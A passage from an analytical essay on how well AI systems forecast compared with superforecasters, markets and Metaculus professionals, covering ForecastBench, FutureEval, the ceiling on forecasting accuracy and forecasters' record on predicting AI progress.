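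AI systems did best on dataset questions, where they had caught up with the superforecasters by May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only these questions and lists systems about ten days after they enter. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, because looking up figures and historical frequencies helps on dataset questions. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

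The institute cautioned that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical extrapolation connecting them to current AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that rankings may shift as more questions are settled and that many of the confidence intervals overlap. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The human data are also limited. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had been settled, compared with 521 forecasts on dataset questions. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally, so the 57 market questions count for half of it.

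### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply published later that month, again objected that the human forecasts date from July 2024. It added that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. It cited randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

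The objection about teamwork is a good one, but ForecastBench uses the median of all the superforecasters' forecasts, which already captures some of the benefit of working as a group. The objection about updating matters less for fairness, because the AI systems also forecast each market question only once. Still, the test leaves out updating, a skill that superforecasters use in practice.

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment about novel events. The institute's own examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both. A lead on market questions could therefore come partly from the same skill at finding and processing data that helps AI on dataset questions.

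Its most serious objection is that some systems may be copying the market. In an earlier post, the institute had reported a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the market prices the model had seen. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times backtest of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did as well as the market, and it wrote in its explanation of one forecast that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

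Superforecasters did better than both the market and the AI, according to Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064. With so few meetings a year, it is hard to tell better judgment from lucky overconfidence.

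The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and no results seem to have come out by early December. Good Judgment expects that the results of a single new round would also become outdated. It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates and questions from people who have real decisions to make.

### The copier line

Dominus examined the copying problem by calculating what a forecaster would score by repeating the market price. The calculation uses the benchmark's data as of August 11, 2026:

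1. The average difficulty of the market questions was 0.0769. Anyone who submitted the price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero, and so an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3.
2. The price that entrants saw was ten days older. Over 3,175 settled questions, its Brier score was 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price, a difference of 0.0076.
3. Anyone who repeated the price they saw would therefore have an index of (1 − √0.0845) × 100, or 70.9. Dominus calls this the copier line.

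Subtracting the superforecasters' lead over the due-date price, 0.0173, from the average difficulty gives an index of 75.6, and subtracting Cassi's lead of 0.0220 gives 76.6. Both match the published leaderboard scores.

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 | 0.235 |
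| The institute's own test models, with the price (median) | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Repeats the price shown to entrants | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Repeats the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The institute runs its own test models on identical questions with and without the market price. Without it, the models barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. With it, they came close to the market's accuracy, but on average their adjustments made the price less accurate. These models lack the research tools of the leading entries, so the result is weak evidence about a system like Cassi's.

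Dominus then compared the market price with the 527 entries that had at least 50 settled market questions. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for testing so many entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Dominus reports that 437 were significantly worse before the correction. A correction normally lowers the count, so the two tests probably define the 5% threshold differently, but by either count about five in six entries did significantly worse.

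Dominus describes these entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the test used the more accurate due-date price. ForecastBench did not supply that price, although a system with web access could have looked it up. Fewer entries would lose in a test against the older price. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 were at or below the copier line for the older price and 239 were at or below the line for the newer one. These counts don't account for luck.

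Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market. Cassi led by 0.0220 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters led by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). Neither lead is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Dominus argues that the results can still be interpreted without the correction because other people had singled out these two before the analysis.

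That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as a reference in 2024, before it had any scores. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it had ranked first on largely the same market questions. About 90 entries were not clearly behind the market. If all of them were exactly as accurate as the market price and their results were independent, the chance of at least one having a p-value of 0.004 or lower would be about 30%.

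Both leads are larger against the older price. If the average difference of 0.0076 applies to their questions, the superforecasters improved on the price they were shown by about 0.025 and Cassi by about 0.030. Some of Cassi's improvement could come from looking up the current price, which takes no forecasting skill. Dominus notes that a forecast close to the market price does not show how the system produced it, and that outside entrants do not publish what information they used. The superforecasters also used the price, and some mentioned it in their written explanations.

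Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047 Brier points, which is much smaller than either one's lead over the market. If the errors are independent, the two confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the superforecasters being 0.020 ahead to Cassi being 0.029 ahead. That range is much wider than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

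### Scores that move while forecasts stay the same

The published index can also mislead readers who compare scores from different dates. In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average difficulty of the questions had risen by about 37%, which lowered everyone's index.

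AI forecasters did improve, however. The April AI's score of 75.8 would be about 71.8 on the August scale, compared with Cassi's 76.6. The best AI was slightly behind the due-date price in April and ahead of it by August.

The superforecasters and the newer AI systems also answered different questions, and some questions leave more room than others to beat the market. Dominus found that entries did better relative to the market when its price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. Half of all market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. But adjusting for this difference moved the superforecasters' lead by only 0.0006, so the difference does not explain the parity result. The adjustment would not account for a more general change, such as market prices having become more accurate since 2024. If they have, Cassi's lead would be more impressive than the superforecasters'.

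### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids several of these problems in FutureEval, a series of contests in which people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to gasoline prices. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site and their clear explanations, answered 99 questions.

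The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so they worked more like a superforecasting team than the people in the ForecastBench comparison did. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

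The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On yes/no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 49% when the Pros gave 60%.

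| Contest | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was beyond reasonable doubt. Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. The bots' 18.8-point improvement by spring 2026 was also too large to be luck, at about four times the standard error implied by the two intervals.

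The change from spring to summer is too small to show that the bots kept gaining. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for that change and 0.935 for the summer gap between bots and Pros. The summer interval in the table is estimated from the 0.935 figure. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is closer to zero but less precise. The spring and summer p-values also look further apart than they should, because Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring, which is about 0.49 when two-sided.

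The spring contest was also less even than it looks from the average. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes/no questions and led by 3.47 on numeric ones, though there were too few questions to establish a difference between the two types.

Individual people still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In summer, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots made the team worse, so the near-tie shows what the best bots can do when someone selects and combines them.

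Much of the recent progress may have come from the software around the models. Metaculus enters its own bots, which use a simple fixed prompt and a news search. The best one placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, when it ran on OpenAI's o3, but the best one in spring 2026 placed 18th of 173. Better models helped too. The ten best-placed outside developers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. In all eight comparisons of the same model at different reasoning settings, the higher setting scored better. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general-purpose models like ChatGPT were about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

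FutureEval also gives separate evidence about Preseen, the startup that claimed to have made $2 million on Kalshi. Two of Preseen's bots finished second and fifth among the 173 in spring, forecasting questions that had not yet been settled. The margins among the top ten were too small to rank them reliably, but the results show that Preseen's systems are among the better AI forecasters.

### The Metaculus Cup

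The Metaculus Cup is a less controlled comparison, because anyone can enter and people and bots compete on one leaderboard. Preseen's AI placed third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. On August 20, shortly before the summer Cup ended, AI systems held five of the top ten places:

| Place | Forecaster | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
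| 2 | benshindel | Human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, mainly because an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results from Ethiopia's electoral board.

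He also calls the Cup results more like an exhibition than a strict head-to-head contest. Entrants choose how many questions to answer, and bots can easily answer all of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple Metaculus bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half. First place in the Cup is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a tie with the Pros, who answered nearly all of their 99 questions.

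The people in these contests may also be using AI. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros do this, FutureEval compares AI working alone with people working with AI. The bots could then become more accurate without closing the gap, because the Pros' forecasts would improve too.

### What the comparisons support about skill

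FutureEval provides the best evidence of forecasting skill in AI, because the top AI systems came close to a strong human team on questions whose answers were not yet known. ForecastBench supports the same conclusion less directly, by comparing AI with human forecasts from 2024 and with market prices that the AI could see. Neither has shown that AI matches the best human forecasters within a margin set in advance, or that it beats them.

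The results also apply mainly to questions that resolve within weeks or months. Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke with in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and the institute was working on a new test to measure the gap.

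## Judging how much room is left above the best forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. Both could be close to the best achievable accuracy or far below it. The Forecasting Research Institute warns against assuming that ForecastBench leaves no room for improvement, because the superforecasters' score is only a human reference point.

### The prediction that AI will not pull ahead

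In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that few real-world tasks are like chess, where computers win because they calculate much faster than people. They think people are already close to the best achievable accuracy in many other tasks, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. Their main example is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

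Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to expect human brains to be near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that the irreducible error of forecasting is not fixed, since better polls lower it. In their view, forecasting needs little heavy computation, so a trained team with fairly simple software can get almost all the accuracy that the data allow. The reply seems to be their latest statement on forecasting.

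The evidence so far suggests that more computation improves forecasts, since higher reasoning settings did so in all eight of Metaculus's spring 2026 comparisons. Forecasting also benefits from reading, which AI does very quickly. When Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for Astral Codex Ten, it produced a forecast citing 212 sources in five minutes for $8. But these results do not show that more computation would make AI much better than a team of people who have several days for each question.

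Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is hard to test. They say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. An AI that only corrected people's overconfidence would beat them without knowing anything more about the world. The phrase "simple automated tools" in their prediction is also vague now that many top forecasters use AI for research.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. AI could meet this standard by beating superforecasters who worked without AI, or by getting a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Polymarket on a representative set of questions.

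That deadline has passed without a clear answer. Cassi's lead over the market price on ForecastBench may meet the platform condition, but many of those questions are not geopolitical, and the lead is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No AI has yet shown a clear lead over superforecasters, and even that would not refute Kapoor and Narayanan, because they compare AI with people who have some software to help them.

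Their other example was persuasion. They predicted that AI would not be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. AI beat every group, including elite debaters, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. The result weakens the general idea that trained people are near the limit in such tasks. It does not settle the prediction, because changing someone's attitude in a text conversation is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

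### What the comparison with sports shows

Daniel Reeves, a co-author of the 2010 study that found markets only slightly better than simple models, writes in AGI Friday that most forecasts are like predicting next month's weather. He thinks AI will become only slightly better than the best human forecasters, at least in the next couple of years.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that sports are a poor guide to other subjects because leagues try to keep games even. Metaculus professionals beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.13 Brier points, while good forecasters beat it by 0.04 on sports, so the limit in sports can't be the limit everywhere.

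The comparison does not show how much room is left above the professionals, as two imaginary sets of questions illustrate:

- Half the questions have a true probability of 1%, like whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The true probabilities of the rest are spread evenly from 25% to 75%. A perfect forecaster beats a constant 50% forecast by 0.24 on the easy half and by 0.02 on the hard half, or 0.13 on average. Professionals who lead by 0.13 are already at the ceiling.
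- Better research could reveal every outcome in advance. A perfect forecaster would lead by 0.25, so professionals who lead by 0.13 have made only about half of the possible gain.

The professionals' score is the same in both cases. The first set is plausible, because half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Showing that there is more room for improvement would require evidence about the hard questions alone.

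Alexander also suggests that some long-range questions may have almost no irreducible error. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might know whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But the answer also depends on future decisions, such as what laws governments will pass, so that understanding might not be enough.

The weather analogy also leaves open how much forecasting can improve. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that forecasters can predict the weather six days ahead much better than they could in 1990, and can predict some broad features of the climate six months ahead, such as a strong El Niño. He accepts that accuracy has a limit but says nobody knows whether it is just above today's best forecasts or far beyond them.

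Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives a reason to expect less from political forecasts than from weather forecasts. Governments react to one another and to predictions, while the weather doesn't change in response to a forecast. Accurate forecasts can still be possible despite such reactions. Suppose a government responds to a published coup forecast f by taking precautions, which makes the true probability 60% minus half of f. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because it lowers the probability to 30%, but a forecast of 40% would match the resulting probability of 40%. Such reactions lower the best achievable accuracy only if they push probabilities toward 50%.

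### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander estimated the ceiling by asking how far AI would get if it improved on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. He calls the results anchors. They use a rough scale based on Metaculus scores:

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general-purpose AI model | 20 |
| Best specialized AI forecaster | 30 |
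| Metaculus professionals | 35 |
| Best human team, in ideal conditions | 40 to 50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

He warns that some of these figures are guesses and that AI helped with the arithmetic. The human reference group is also open to dispute, since Hatch notes that Metaculus professionals are not the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters.

The "markets over simple models" anchor gives a ceiling of 56. It assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple statistical models in the 2010 study, which was 3% to 6% of the typical error. That ceiling looks too high. Cutting the professionals' typical error by 3% to 6% would lower their Brier score, which is about 0.12, by 6% to 12%. If the 65 points between the professionals and perfect foresight shrink in roughly the same proportion, the gain is 4 to 8 points, for a ceiling of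 about 39 to 43. Reaching 56 would require closing about a third of that gap.

Samotsvety is a team of star forecasters whose published record suggests a score of about 50, which is 15 points above other professionals. This anchor puts the ceiling at 65 by assuming that AI will beat Samotsvety by the same margin. Alexander notes that the team's record is partly an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. That would cut the team's lead to 5 points and put the ceiling at 45.

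Alexander gets 85 by analogy with chess, where the best programs can now give a top player a head start of about 2.4 pawns. He rounds this to three and treats it as three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. Adding three 15-point gaps gives 80 if he starts from the professionals and 95 if he starts from Samotsvety, so 85 is a compromise. If Samotsvety scored 40 instead of 50, the gap would shrink to 5 points and the result would be only 50 to 55.

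Alexander says the chess anchor concerns how close people get to perfect play, so it does not matter that chess is easier for AI to learn. But chess has no dice or hidden information, so the gap between a champion and perfect play is all learning error. That gap can't be used to estimate how much of the error in political forecasting is irreducible.

The three anchors estimate what the ceiling would be if AI repeated some past advance. None of them uses data on how predictable world events are, and with more cautious inputs all three estimates fall to between 39 and 55.

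### What a gain of 4 to 12 points would mean

Alexander also worked out the practical gain each anchor implies. If a market dominated by strong forecasters gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens, the AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the anchor.

A gain of four points sounds small, but it implies large differences from the market. If the AI is calibrated, its average forecast for the events that happen is

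50% + 2 × (average squared distance from 50%)

An average of 54% therefore requires an average squared distance of 0.02, or a typical distance of 14 points. The AI would forecast 64% or 36% when the market price is 50%, and the outcome it favored would happen 64% of the time. The last column of the table gives the number of independent questions, all priced at 50%, that a paired test would need to detect the lead with 80% power.

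| Anchor | AI's average forecast for events that happen | Typical distance from the market's 50% | Gain in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models (56) | 54% | 14 points | 0.02 | 360 |
| Samotsvety over professionals (65) | 56% | 17 points | 0.03 | 230 |
| Chess (85) | 62% | 24 points | 0.06 | 100 |

If AI ever reached even the lowest of the three anchors, a few hundred questions would be enough to show it. At the rate of improvement Astral Codex Ten gives, about 0.9 points a month, AI would rise from 30 in mid-2026 to about 52 two years later, far above the professionals but below all three anchors. Alexander expects the question to be settled by then. Two years could show whether AI stalls near the human level, but not how far above that level the ceiling is.

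### Why AI might stop improving

Alexander sees forecasting as a test case for AI in general. If AI stalls at the human level in forecasting, he thinks Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about other skills too. Reeves disagrees, and compares Alexander's reasoning to concluding that superintelligence is unlikely to matter because AI cannot beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting.

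Reeves is right if AI stalls because it has reached the ceiling, since a ceiling on predicting elections is little evidence of limits in engineering or medicine. A stall well below the ceiling would be more worrying for those who expect AI to surpass people at most tasks. It could happen because forecasters get so little feedback. Even when an AI correctly gives events a 60% chance, about 40% of them don't happen, so learning to forecast slightly better takes a great many settled questions. Several signs can help distinguish the two kinds of stall.

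### Whether independent systems agree

If two forecasters have the same information and are both at the ceiling, they must give the same probabilities, because each question has only one best forecast. If equally accurate systems disagree, at least one is below the ceiling, and the size of the disagreement sets a minimum for the room left. Averaging two equally good systems would gain 0.02, as much as the lowest of Alexander's anchors, only if their forecasts typically differed by 28 points.

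Professionals' and bots' forecasts had not fully converged in spring 2026. Metaculus's reported confidence interval for its spring contest implies that the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome typically differed by about a fifth (for example, 50% versus 60%). On a yes/no question, a gap of 10 points implies at least 0.0025 Brier points of room for improvement, though some of the gap may reflect differences in what the two teams knew.

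In a few other cases, forecasters have given similar estimates. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's estimate was 7%, Preseen's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The two systems put the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, at 1% and 2.2%. Agreement on such unlikely events is weak evidence that the systems are near the best achievable accuracy, since any sensible forecaster would give a low number.

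Systems can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Most AI forecasters run on one of a few leading models, which learned from much of the same text. If all of them overestimate the chance of ceasefires by 10 percentage points, this worsens each system's Brier score on those questions by 0.01 on average but causes no disagreement between them. Adding more systems of the same kind would not reveal the error.

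Market prices are an even more obvious reason for forecasts to agree. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and for nine of them it was above 0.99. One of the 30 top-ranked entries was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. A good independent forecaster would also often agree with a good market, so these figures do not prove copying.

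The best check is to compare systems that were not given the price. Without it, the institute's test models barely beat a constant 50% forecast and were clearly far from the best achievable accuracy. ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for forecasts made without the price, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

### Whether combining forecasts still helps

If a combination of two forecasters reliably beats the better one, the better one had room to improve. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that no room is left, since both forecasters may be missing the same information.

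In November 2025, the *AIA Forecaster* team at the hedge fund Bridgewater tested its system on questions from heavily traded prediction markets. The system was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so even these markets had some room for improvement. By contrast, combining entries brought little or no gain in the challenges on children's lives and Dutch births.

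Metaculus could run a more demanding test with its existing data by averaging the forecasts of its professionals and its ten best bots. If the combined forecast reliably beat both groups on new questions, neither group would be at the ceiling. If it did no better, both groups might be near the ceiling, or they might be relying on the same news and making the same mistakes.

### Whether more computation and data still help

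The higher reasoning setting did better in all eight of Metaculus's comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the settings made no difference, this would happen by luck only about once in 256 times. Those models therefore still had learning error that could be removed. The comparisons are weaker evidence about the leading specialized systems, which may already have made most of these gains.

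Contest rankings are a poor way to spot a plateau. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's own bots placed 37th in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, 23rd that fall and 33rd in spring 2026. The first two results differ by 14 places, even though they came from the same model with the same news search. The human competition also changes from one Cup to the next.

Sports forecasting shows signs of a real ceiling. Alexander asked an AI coding agent to repeat the 2010 study with recent bets from Polymarket and Kalshi. The agent reported almost the same results, even though far more money now goes through prediction markets, but Alexander could not follow its reasoning and does not vouch for the results. If they are right, they support Reeves on sports but do not settle the question for geopolitics.

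New data need a separate test because they can raise the best achievable accuracy. Researchers could give several AI systems the same archive of documents, without market prices, and increase computation until their scores stop improving. They could then add new sources, such as local-language reporting or private polls. If scores rose again, the earlier plateau would have reflected the limits of the archive. If they did not, either the new sources added little or the systems could not use them. Researchers could check which by giving the same sources to skilled human forecasters.

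## Forecasting AI progress

Good forecasters have recently done worst on AI itself. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and by that summer mathematicians had solved only one. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI settled another in September, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

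Either forecasters made an avoidable mistake, or AI progress is too noisy for anyone to have done much better. Some experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem.

### Telling noise from bias

Noise makes progress faster than expected on some questions and slower on others, while a bias pushes most of the errors in one direction. If b is a forecaster's average error, then

average squared error = b² + variance of the errors

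The b² term is learning error, and someone who discovers b can remove it by shifting every forecast by that amount. The variance contains the irreducible error and any mistakes that differ from question to question.

A forecaster who knows that AI progress is erratic can give wide ranges, so noisy progress doesn't excuse frequent surprises. A better check is to see where each outcome fell within the forecaster's range. Over many independent questions, if each range is divided into ten equally probable parts, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each part for a calibrated forecaster.

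| Where the outcomes fall | Likely explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the range | Progress is noisy, and forecasters know how noisy | Better information |
| Too often at both ends | Forecasters are overconfident | Wider ranges |
| Mostly at one end | Forecasters are biased | Shifting the forecasts |

Forecasters' revisions offer another check. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability later should raise it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests a bias. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracked when individual forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024 most moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 most moved them later. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Two reversals in three years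 don't look like a steady bias, but forecasters mostly moved together, which suggests they were reacting to the same news.

### The record up to 2025

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had been settled by June 2023. Across all 69, the outcomes fell evenly within the forecast ranges, with no sign of bias, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

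The forecasts on AI questions beat a maximally vague forecast about 70% of the time. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus (higher is better). Prieto could not tell whether the score was lower because AI questions are harder or because they attracted less effort.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

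| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four. If the figures are the chances they gave to progress at least that fast, and the four results were independent, the probabilities can be combined using Fisher's method, a standard test. Calibrated forecasters would then have a less than 1% chance of being at least as surprised as the superforecasters and about a 13% chance of being at least as surprised as the experts, so the experts may simply have been unlucky.

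The superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general habit of expecting little change doesn't explain their errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the experts, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend.

The 421 people who took the AI Digest survey, mostly followers of a newsletter about AI, already expected fast progress. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published the results.

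| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
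| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average, with a standard error of about 6. This bias is too small to distinguish from luck, and correcting it would have removed only about 28% of the squared error. The group's clearest failure was on revenue, which many respondents assumed would double or triple but which grew about 4.8-fold.

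### The record since summer 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the panel, including Todd's own from August 2025, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
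| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of the panel) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

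Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but all five forecasts were too low. His only forecast that might prove too high was $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

The FrontierMath forecasts suggest that some of the error was avoidable. The AI Digest respondents correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, with more recent information, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. He blames two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also read scores on the wrong scale. When a score is low and growing at a steady percentage rate, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts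 improved once he corrected both mistakes.

Other forecasters expected too much. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast speed, and in July they revised that estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which none of them did.

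AI progress exceeded the superforecasters' benchmark forecasts but fell short of many of those in *AI 2027*. Unusually fast progress alone would have exceeded everyone's forecasts, so a good part of each group's error came from the view of AI it started with.

### Why 40 questions may count as three

Errors in the same direction are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because a single cause can produce many of them. For example, a better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within months, and revenue soon after. If the errors on 40 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.3), or about three.

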